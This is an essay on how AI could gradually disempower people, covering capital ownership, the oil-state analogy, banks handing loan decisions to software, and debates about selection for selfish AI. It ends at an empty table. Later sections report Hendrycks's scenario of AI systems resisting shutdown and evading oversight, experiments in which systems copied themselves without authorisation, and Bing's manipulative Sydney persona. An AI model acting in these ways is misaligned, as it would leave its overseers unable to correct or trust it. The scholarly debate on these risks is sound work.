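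People could also lose control of assets they still own on paper. An investor with a small stake in a thousand companies has little reason to watch any one of them, and its managers know far more about it than she does. Beren expects this gap to widen if the managers are AI systems that work faster than any human overseer. If managers quietly took 2 per cent of her assets each year, through fees or by issuing new shares to themselves, this would reduce her wealth as much as spending another 2 per cent. In the earlier example, she would end up with 3 per cent of the reinvestor's wealth instead of 8.

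An owner who was robbed might not even be able to prove it. The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* suggests that as AI makes false information easier to produce, people will find it harder to prove what they own or to check that they are receiving all the income from it.

### The dispute over share ownership

Whether people could live on ownership depends largely on whether AI managers would serve the owners faithfully. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, self-described rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that people who no longer earned wages would still own capital, and that superhuman AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them. If they earned more than that, governments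 could tax it at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

The notes accept that economic power would become extremely concentrated, but among humans. They put the chance that all humans lose power if AI systems do what people want at roughly a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of Kulveit's paper replied that good advice is useless to someone who is not allowed to act on it. Most Americans could not legally buy shares in the leading AI companies while those companies were private. But the same barrier would stop most AI systems, so it mainly enriches the people who are allowed to invest. The reply is therefore about which humans would own the economy, and it supports the notes' conclusion.

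A more troubling reply is that losing one's savings becomes far more dangerous once nobody can go back to work. A worker who loses hers to fraud, a crash or a change in the law can still live on her wages, whereas a retiree may be left with nothing.

AI systems could become rich despite competition. Competition reduces companies' profits, but some still earn more than their costs, reinvest the surplus and become very large. If a few AI systems did the same, they could eventually own a large part of the economy. Taxing them might be as hard as taxing multinational companies, since an AI system could describe any purchase as a business expense.

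Trammell and Patel's essay drew the same objection. In a comment beneath it, a contributor to Kulveit's paper predicts that AI systems will end up owning nearly all capital. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the essay's unstated assumptions, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that everyone goes on respecting private property however large the fortunes become.

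Both sides expect that people who start with little capital would come to depend on someone else's decisions. They disagree about whether a human would make those decisions. The answer matters a great deal to the last few owners, but less to people with little capital, such as a garment worker in Bangladesh.

### Taxes, funds and grants

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that this would hurt workers as long as they are still needed, because less investment means fewer machines for each of them to use. This is a good reason to wait, but capital may be harder to tax later if higher returns let investors shift it between countries faster. An investor with equal holdings in two countries might put all new money into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 per cent, he would need about a decade to hold twice as much there as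 in the other country, compared with at most a year at 100 per cent.

A special tax on robots would probably be useful only while automation is partial. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* finds this in an economic model where the government also pays everyone a lump sum.

Governments could instead own shares on their citizens' behalf. Norway's public wealth fund, built from oil revenue, held roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian. It owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, but its rules bar it from investing in most private companies. Alaska has a smaller fund that pays every resident a dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year.

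A fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would fall behind full reinvestors, as the person in the example does, unless it kept receiving new capital. If every other owner had to give it 1 per cent of their holdings each year, in shares, and reinvested the rest, the fund's share of all capital would settle at one-fifth, the transfer rate divided by the payout rate, whatever return capital earned. A 2 per cent transfer would raise that share to two-fifths. A modest levy could therefore preserve a large public stake indefinitely, provided that owners could not move their capital out of reach and the government kept paying.

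Capital grants give the assets to individuals, who may find them easier to defend than a yearly payment. Piketty proposes a minimum inheritance for everyone, which he discussed on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. In his illustration, each person would receive 60 per cent of average wealth at the age of 25. The United States offers a much smaller grant of $1,000, invested in shares, to children born from 2025 to 2028. A fixed sum would soon be inadequate in a fast-growing economy. At a continuously compounded return of 20 per cent, $1,000 becomes about $37,000 in 18 years, so a child born then and given $1,000 would start with a thirty-seventh of what the first child had. Piketty's version avoids this because it rises with average wealth.

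People can also sell what they receive. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that later collapsed, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of Russian industry. The sellers could still work, but Trammell and Patel think a family that spent its capital in a fully automated economy could hardly ever recover. They suggest that the government might need to limit how fast people spend, and also require the richest to spend more. Citizens can't sell their share of a public fund, but a single government decision can cut everyone's income from it, as when Alaska's governor roughly halved the state's dividend in 2016.

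### Whether AI systems should own anything

Beren proposes preventing AI systems from becoming independent economic actors that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. A ban on AI ownership would block the most direct way for capital to pass from humans to AI systems. But the ban might be easy to evade, because an AI system can run a company that owns property, with a human shareholder who signs whatever the system sends him.

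A ban would also weaken Hanson's case for shared law. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI system with wages and savings would have something to lose in a revolution, while one with no legal standing would not. Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion from game theory. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would each do best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, even though the conflict would harm both. If AI systems could make contracts and hold property, as companies do, both sides could gain more from continued trade. That gain would shrink as human work lost its value, though people would still have land and capital to trade with.

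The two approaches conflict, because the savings that give an AI system a reason to keep the peace also allow it to become richer than human owners. One possible compromise is to limit how much each system could own. Because an AI system can copy itself, the limit would have to apply to all its copies together, and somebody would have to be able to identify them.

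## Whether governments would still need their citizens

People who lived on dividends, public funds or land payments would need a government to enforce their claims. Governments protect their citizens today partly because citizens pay taxes, fight in wars and can overthrow them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these reasons at about the same time.

### Taxes, soldiers, officials and compliance

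Income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half the revenue of a typical rich country, so its government loses money when workers are ill, unemployed or poorly educated. If AI companies earned most of the income and paid most of the tax, the government would raise more revenue by building a power station than by building a school.

A government also needs people to use force on its behalf, and they can refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The police and soldiers did not fire, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. In China that May, a general had refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but in early June other units went in and killed at least several hundred people. Refusal is therefore an unreliable protection, and autonomous weapons would remove it unless engineers designed them to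 reject some orders. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on them.

Officials apply the law with some judgement, as when a benefits clerk overlooks a late form. Governments have good reasons to automate this work. Software is cheap and consistent, and an obedient AI system does not take bribes or build a rival power base. But an automated system may miss what a clerk would notice. In the 2010s, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency stopped checking suspected overpayments by hand and let software estimate people's fortnightly earnings from their annual income. The agency demanded money from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. The government scrapped the scheme in 2020 after a legal challenge.

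Finally, governments rely on most people to pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced to. In 1990 millions of Britons refused to pay the poll tax, a flat local charge, and the government announced its abolition the following year. Better information can partly replace voluntary cooperation. The US tax authority estimates that Americans fail to report about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers also report, but 55 per cent of the income that nobody else reports. A government that raised its revenue by taxing a few large AI companies would hardly need the public's cooperation to collect it.

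### Rights in exchange for taxes and armies

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers granted rights largely because they needed money and men for their wars, and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 to pay for a war against the Scots. When states later raised mass armies, they had to bargain with many more people. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam.

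Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to public services. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to educate its population, and educated people may demand more say. The researchers cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations.

But a state can depend on people for a long time without giving them much power. In the nineteenth century, Prussia conscripted its men and sent most of its children to school, yet until 1918 its voting system gave rich taxpayers far more weight than poor ones. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that Western governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars and rebellions because they feared their people and wanted to teach them obedience. AI surveillance could reduce that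 fear even if the economy still needed educated workers.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare governments in an AI economy with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from selling a resource such as oil or minerals and little from taxing citizens. Many rentier states suffer from a "resource curse", with slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that earned their money from AI would, like rentier states, lose their incentive to invest in people.

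In their account, companies stop hiring because AI is cheaper, so wages and income tax disappear. The government then relies on taxes from AI companies and their suppliers of land, energy and chips. Schools and support for small firms no longer increase its revenue, so it spends less on them. Parents may still prefer human teachers, but parents without wages cannot pay them and the government has no financial reason to. If the government used its AI revenue to give everyone an income, it might fall behind rival states that spent theirs on more AI.

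Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to prepare their people for other work. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

Competition between states is central to their case, and they illustrate it with ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of warriors in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron later let states arm large numbers of infantry, and power became less concentrated. Weapons that needed no soldiers might reverse this, and a state that preferred to rely on its citizens might not be able to compete.

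Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5 per cent across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and a rise in the corporate share towards those levels would be a warning. The measure could be falsely reassuring, though, if the government paid people an allowance and taxed what they bought, because money that came from AI companies would then be counted as sales tax revenue.

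They attribute modern states' greater concern for their people to moral ideas and growing wealth as well as to incentives. AI would probably increase wealth. If output grew tenfold and the cost of today's public services did not rise, those services would take up a tenth of their present share of output. A government would then need much less reason to keep providing them.

### Whether oil weakens democracy

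Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, including a democracy score from 0 to 10. His model predicted a state's score from its oil exports as a percentage of GDP five years earlier. It also allowed for mineral exports, income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's previous score.

Each extra percentage point of GDP from oil exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. In Kuwait and Nigeria, where oil exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, that is a difference of roughly 1.5 points. About a quarter of any fall carries over into the score five years later, so oil exports that stayed at this level would eventually lower the score by about 2 points.

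The predicted harm was much smaller in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, the predicted fall in its score was 0.93 points if income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Ross noted that large discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Farm exports had no such effect anywhere. This fits the idea that dependence on workers matters, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private producers instead of the government.

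Ross's test of taxation gives the comparison with AI weaker support. Governments that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic, but accounting for taxation reduced the apparent effect of oil by only 17 per cent. The link between taxation and democracy also faded when he used tax figures from two or three years earlier instead of one. In separate tests, government spending accounted for about 7 per cent of the oil effect and military spending for 6 per cent. His tax measure included taxes on company profits as well as on wages and shopping, so it cannot show what would happen if taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on people.

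Comparing different countries can also mislead. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, and whatever made it one may explain why it remained one. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did so, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo took this approach much further in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011). Their data covered 168 countries and went back to 1800, so they could observe many countries before they had any oil income. They compared each country with its own past and with similar countries that had little oil. They found no long-run tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil income grew, and some results suggested the opposite. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites an example from Latin America,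 where the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the oil profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. They found the harmful effect after that, as we would expect. If they are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that failed to tax AI companies would still need money from its citizens, who might have little left to tax.

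Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, estimate that there are many hundreds of books and articles on the subject, but researchers still disagree about cause and effect. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. This is narrower than the claim that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, and less worrying for people who already live in a democracy.

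### What Norway and the Gulf can show

Norway became independent in 1905 and had been a stable democracy with honest officials for over sixty years when it discovered large amounts of oil. Drago and Laine treat Norway as evidence that good institutions can defeat the resource curse, but doubt that many countries could copy it. They cite a 2019 study in which most states became less democratic after finding oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Princeton University describes a similar result from a model of resource-rich regions, where those that start with more education and social trust are more likely to keep varied economies and strong institutions. But a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can push even these regions into a dependence that is hard to escape.

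This is encouraging for established democracies, but Norway has always needed its people. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, army and tax office. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall while its citizens keep their usual sources of influence.

Autocracies with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

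The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in oil-rich autocracies to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had fought a long rebellion in the south, and spending on the public helped keep him in power. Drago and Laine reply that a government with advanced AI could detect most plots early, and that a ruler who made concessions under threat could withdraw them once the threat passed.

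The Gulf states also complicate the idea that being needed brings rights. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work there, but they have few political rights and can lose their right to stay. The citizens, whose labour matters much less to the economy, receive secure government jobs and generous benefits. One possible answer is that employers can easily replace any one migrant, while the ruling families rely on citizens for loyalty. If so, being hard to replace protects people, and AI would threaten that too.

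Every oil state has still relied on some workers, soldiers and officials. The evidence therefore comes from governments that lost one reason to care about their people but kept several others. It may understate what would happen if all the reasons disappeared, but it offers no way to estimate by how much.

### Pensioners and disabled people

Rich democracies already spend a great deal on people who do no paid work. Public pensions cost the average OECD country about 8 per cent of GDP, and politicians who try to cut them often regret it, because older people vote in large numbers. Disabled people have even less economic power, but they have also won rights. In 1977 about 150 disabled activists and their supporters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for almost four weeks, until the US government signed rules against discrimination.

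Defenders of the dependence argument can reply that these groups live among citizens who are needed. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. The activists in San Francisco also had outside help, including hot meals from the Black Panther Party.

The worst case on record gives this reply some support. In 1940 and 1941, Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in gas chambers, selecting them partly by whether they could work. In August 1941, the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen preached that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and badly wounded soldiers might be next. Hitler suspended the gassings three weeks later, although staff continued to kill patients less openly. Historians disagree about how much the sermon influenced his decision, but it appealed to workers and soldiers the regime badly needed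 for the war.

If AI did all the work, people whose labour was no longer needed would have no workers the government still needed to speak up for them, but they would make up almost the entire electorate. Pensioners today compete with schools and workers' pay for public money, whereas nearly every voter in a fully automated country would want public payments to continue. Their votes would protect them very well if elections still decided what the government did, but would not help much if the government could ignore the result and nobody could force it out.

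### Depending on the state for an income

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using redistribution to make up for falling labour income would move the problem from the economy to the state. A government that taxes wages depends on its citizens' work and cooperation. If it taxed AI companies instead and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government, but it would need much less from them.

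A nurse who joins a general strike today gives up a few days' pay, and the government loses her work and her taxes. If she lived on a state allowance instead, she would have no work or taxes to withhold, and the government could stop paying it.

Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty in other remedies. If people asked the state to protect them from harmful AI-made culture, the state would gain more control over what they read and watch. If voters had more direct power over the state, its decisions would become more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

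This is a good argument for redistributing wealth carefully but a poor argument against redistributing it, because people with no wages and no allowance would have even less power. Governments have also paid pensions for generations without using them to silence pensioners, although they had other reasons to restrain themselves. A country could reduce the danger by giving people assets as well as payments, or by writing the right to an income into its constitution. These steps would be easiest to take while the government still relied on taxpayers.

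### Conflict and reversal

The arguments above mostly describe losses that lead to further losses. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only this reinforcing feedback and leave out the opposite kind, in which a harm provokes people to reduce it. He directs this objection at Kulveit and colleagues and at the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller AI harms accumulating until society collapses.

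Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people who lose their jobs or autonomy look for an explanation, and that if many of them blame AI, they can organise against it. People who make a living from AI, such as employees of AI companies and their suppliers, would organise too. He imagines a conflict between these "AI-loyalists" and the "anti-AI radicals". He expects governments in Europe, China and the United States to respond differently from one another, so he doubts Kulveit and colleagues' view that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

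The conflict could start before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. If enough people fear losing control to AI, they could act to prevent it, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, but mainly to argue that an automated security force would make them ineffective. They also propose remedies, such as limits on AI ownership and faster democratic processes, so they evidently think people could act. Jedlička's criticism applies more to their default scenario, in which very few people seem to fight back.

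The protests he cites had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, failed against some 12,000 troops and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death. In the Swing Riots of 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But farmers still needed labourers at harvest time, and many stopped using the machines for years, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé.

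Conflict could also speed up the loss of human influence, because a government that feared an uprising would have more reason to automate its police. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He does not say how to tell which outcome is likely. His critique gives strong reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but less reason to think it improbable.

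### Resistance so far

Jedlička sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and strikes by creative workers. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. They won because the studios needed scripts, so the case supports both Jedlička's view and the dependence argument.

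AI companies' staff have had similar leverage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against helping the US military analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. The next year California passed a law protecting some AI whistleblowers. Engineers will find it harder to put pressure on their employers as AI takes over more of their work.

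Americans have become more worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. Voters can still act on such worries. In November 2025, Georgia's voters removed two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a prominent issue.

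Governments have acted both for and against AI regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024 and has since postponed the law's rules for high-risk uses.

Society is less passive than the gradual scenarios suggest. But all of this happened while companies still needed staff and governments still needed taxpayers, so it is weak evidence of how much resistance could achieve once they no longer do.

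Some people argue that societies can deal with problems when they appear, as they did with dangerous factories and polluted air. This is plausible for visible harms such as unemployment, which voters would notice while they still had influence. But the response can be slow. Australia took over four years to end Robodebt, and Britain's first effective factory law came in 1833, about sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mill.

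Much therefore depends on how fast AI advances. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, Americans would have about five presidential elections in which to respond. In their five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, which is less than one presidential term.

Rising incomes could also hide the loss of influence. People protest when they lose jobs or their bills rise, but few would protest because corporate taxes had risen from 12 to 40 per cent of government revenue.

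## How decisions and culture could pass from humans to machines

People can also lose influence one decision at a time. When a firm lets software take over a task, people have no obvious occasion to protest, particularly if the software does the task well. Software might first give advice. People might then accept that advice by default, later approve decisions they don't understand, and finally stop approving the decisions at all.

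### A bank's lending decisions

Suppose a regional bank lends to small businesses. At first, a loan officer reads each application, visits the bakery or garage, and looks at an AI system's estimate of the risk before deciding for herself. Even at this stage, the bank could hardly do without the estimate. If half of all applicants have a 2 per cent chance of defaulting and the other half have a 10 per cent chance, a bank that can't tell them apart must charge everyone enough to cover an average risk of 6 per cent. A rival with better software can offer the safer half a lower rate, which leaves the first bank lending to the riskier half at a rate that covers only a 6 per cent risk.

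At the second stage, the system fills in a decision and the officer must justify any change in writing. When a borrower defaults, her manager blames the software if she accepted its decision but questions her if she overruled it, so she learns to object only in glaring cases. Rivals now answer customers within the hour, which leaves no time to visit bakeries. The bank also stops teaching new staff how to judge a business, because it expects software to do so soon. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it, and the resulting lack of skilled people makes the replacement more necessary.

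By the third stage, the officer signs 200 decisions a day, or one every two and a half minutes. The system relies on thousands of patterns in payment records, and nobody at the bank could reconstruct its reasoning. The bank could switch to a simpler model that its staff could follow, but if that model predicted defaults less well, the bank would lose its safe customers again. The law may keep the officer in her job. European Union law generally bars firms from letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score could itself count as such a decision if the lender relied on it heavily, so a human signature may not be enough to comply. American lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Software can write these explanations, but an officer who doesn't understand a decision can't tell whether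 the explanation gives the real reasons.

At the fourth stage, the bank removes the officer. It may also stop giving the system rules for individual loans and instead tell it to raise profits without exceeding a limit on losses. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) tells a fictional story of firms going through a similar change. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months without needing to correct anything. Later they give it open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

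A bank might stop having an officer review its system's decisions because the reviews cost more than they save. Suppose each review costs $30 of the officer's time, each mistake by the system would cost $10,000, and she catches half of the mistakes. Her reviews save the bank money only if the system gets more than 0.6 per cent of cases wrong. If she also overrules one good decision in a hundred, at a cost of $2,000 each time, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent. Below that error rate, human review loses the bank money even though it still prevents some mistakes.

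However, the bank may not know how often the system is wrong. Even if the system makes no mistakes on a thousand loans, its true error rate could be as high as about one in 330, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That rate is tolerable if a mistake costs $10,000, but not if the mistake is a flaw that misjudges every borrower in a region at once. Loans also take years to go bad, so the bank could dismiss its officers long before it discovered the flaw.

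### Dependence and control

Some lenders have already reached the fourth stage for individual loans. Upstart, an American company that arranges loans online, reported in early 2025 that about nine in ten of its loans needed no human involvement. But people still controlled the business. When interest rates rose in 2022, investors became less willing to fund its loans, and its lending fell by more than half within a year.

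People depend on a system if they do worse without it, and they have lost control of it if they can no longer change what it does, even when they want to. Dependence can turn into a loss of control even if the system stays the same, because doing without it becomes too expensive. A bank at the first stage could switch its software off in an afternoon and do only slightly worse. At the fourth stage, it would have to spend years hiring and training officers while its rivals took its customers.

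### Selection for selfish systems

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will change AI systems as well as the firms that use them. He argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems, by which he means ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in success, and inheritance. AI systems seem to meet all three, because firms adapt them to different uses, copy the successful ones and discard the rest. Rainey sets similar conditions for mergers of humans and AI.

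In Hendrycks's example, some firms tell their AI systems not to break the law, while less responsible firms tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of system can do everything the first can, as well as a few profitable things the first can't. If each firm copies whichever rival is doing best, the second kind can spread without any firm wanting a dishonest system. Suppose it starts as 1 per cent of all systems, and its ratio to the first kind grows by 5 per cent with each software update. It would make up half of all systems after about 94 updates, which would take nearly eight years if firms update every month, but three months if they update every day.

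Hendrycks expects selfish AI systems to protect themselves once they spread. They might persuade their overseers that having an off-switch makes the systems less reliable, or become so involved in power grids and financial markets that nobody dares to turn them off. If AI systems also designed their successors, many generations could pass within minutes, and the human designers' intentions would soon be irrelevant.

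Penalties can reverse this kind of selection. If breaking the law earned a bank an extra $1 million a year and regulators caught it one year in ten, a fine of more than $10 million would give honest systems the advantage. But this works only if regulators can recognise the offence, which is harder when nobody understands how the system makes its decisions.

### Breeding instead of blind selection

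In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which is why many breeds are gentle and obedient. People also decide which AI systems to develop, copy and sell. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. As long as developers, customers and regulators prefer obedient systems, a selfish system should be at a disadvantage.

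Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures revealed after terrorists blew up one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its designers understand it less well. But farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, although the potatoes they bred were occasionally poisonous.

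The comparison with airlines works best when the people at risk choose the product. A passenger can switch airlines after a crash, but a baker wrongly rejected by a lending system has no say in which system the bank buys. The bank's records also won't show that the rejection was a mistake.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise a different objection. Cattle breeders choose traits such as milk yield, which don't affect people's ability to control cattle, whereas AI developers choose systems for their intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the argument from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that selecting for intelligence could erode human control even while people still do the breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than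 any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a weak example, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Companies now want AI agents that act independently and get around obstacles, and those abilities could help a system evade control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders have to judge a complex AI system by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The bank's thousand successful loans don't rule out such failures either. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation.

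Both sides agree that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry thinks such systems will probably appear eventually, by accident or because someone creates them deliberately. He accepts that attempts to eliminate them would favour those best at hiding, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI helps to hunt down the dangerous systems.

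Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that ordinary competition will make AI selfish, but the dependence argument doesn't assume selfish AI. The people who shape AI can choose traits that suit themselves, as breeders do with animals. Boudry himself compares AI designed to hold people's attention to cigarettes, which companies made addictive for profit. An obedient lending system serves the bank. If the bank no longer needed small businesses as customers, the system could ignore them and still do exactly what the bank asked.

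### Ideas that need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, treating beliefs, customs and stories as things that compete to be copied. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and money do, while others spread by exploiting fear or vanity. Until now, all of them have needed people to remember them and pass them on, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out.

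The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand American members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. But an idea can do enormous harm before it runs out of followers. In 1856 a teenage prophet told the Xhosa people of southern Africa that their ancestors would return and drive out the Europeans if they killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. Many did, and perhaps 40,000 people starved before the movement collapsed.

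According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI could remove even this limit by taking over the creation, spread and selection of ideas. If AI systems only write songs and articles, people still decide which ones to share, and even if the systems also recommend what to read, people are still the audience. An idea can outlive the community it harms only when AI systems are themselves a large part of the audience and act on what they read.

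Suppose many banks' lending systems learn from one another to treat small farms as bad risks. Today, if this ruined enough farming towns, the banks would lose customers and have a reason to reconsider. But if the banks earned most of their money by lending to AI-run companies, their systems could keep treating small farms this way even after the towns had emptied.

An early and mostly harmless example involved Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2023, which sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and later models were trained on the text. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can make unrelated models behave like Sydney. Machines could therefore reproduce this character easily, but it spread largely because people found it fascinating. AI companies now usually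 adjust their public models to suppress it, which is the sort of control Boudry and Friederich have in mind.

AI could also speed up cultural change while people were still the audience. Advertisers already test versions of a message to see which gets the most clicks, and AI could test far more versions of a conspiracy theory or a political slogan. People have taken decades to become more wary of spam, online propaganda and addictive apps, but they might have much less time to learn to recognise each new kind of manipulation.

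People may find it difficult to opt out of using AI. An AI companion can offer endless patience to someone who has few friends. As more of social life passes through AI systems, a person who avoids them may also find it harder to take part. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

But AI systems still depend on people to run power stations, chip factories and data centres. An idea that destroyed human communities would eventually shut down the machines that spread it. That old limit on harmful ideas would disappear only to the extent that AI had already taken over the economy, so the cultural argument depends partly on the economic one. People can also guide culture deliberately. Boudry and Friederich note that societies have codified their laws and standardised their languages instead of leaving them to evolve, and societies could set rules for AI-made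 culture too.

### Skills after AI assistance

The best evidence on whether people lose skills after relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a small camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors performed worse without AI after getting used to it.

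That 2025 study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If it was real and due to AI, about 60 more patients in every thousand left an unassisted examination with no adenoma found.

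The Hospitalist reports that, after the software arrived, the centres decided at random which colonoscopies would use it. The doctors therefore could not have picked particular kinds of patient to examine without it. But the study compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study included 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired.

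A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
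|---|---|---|---|
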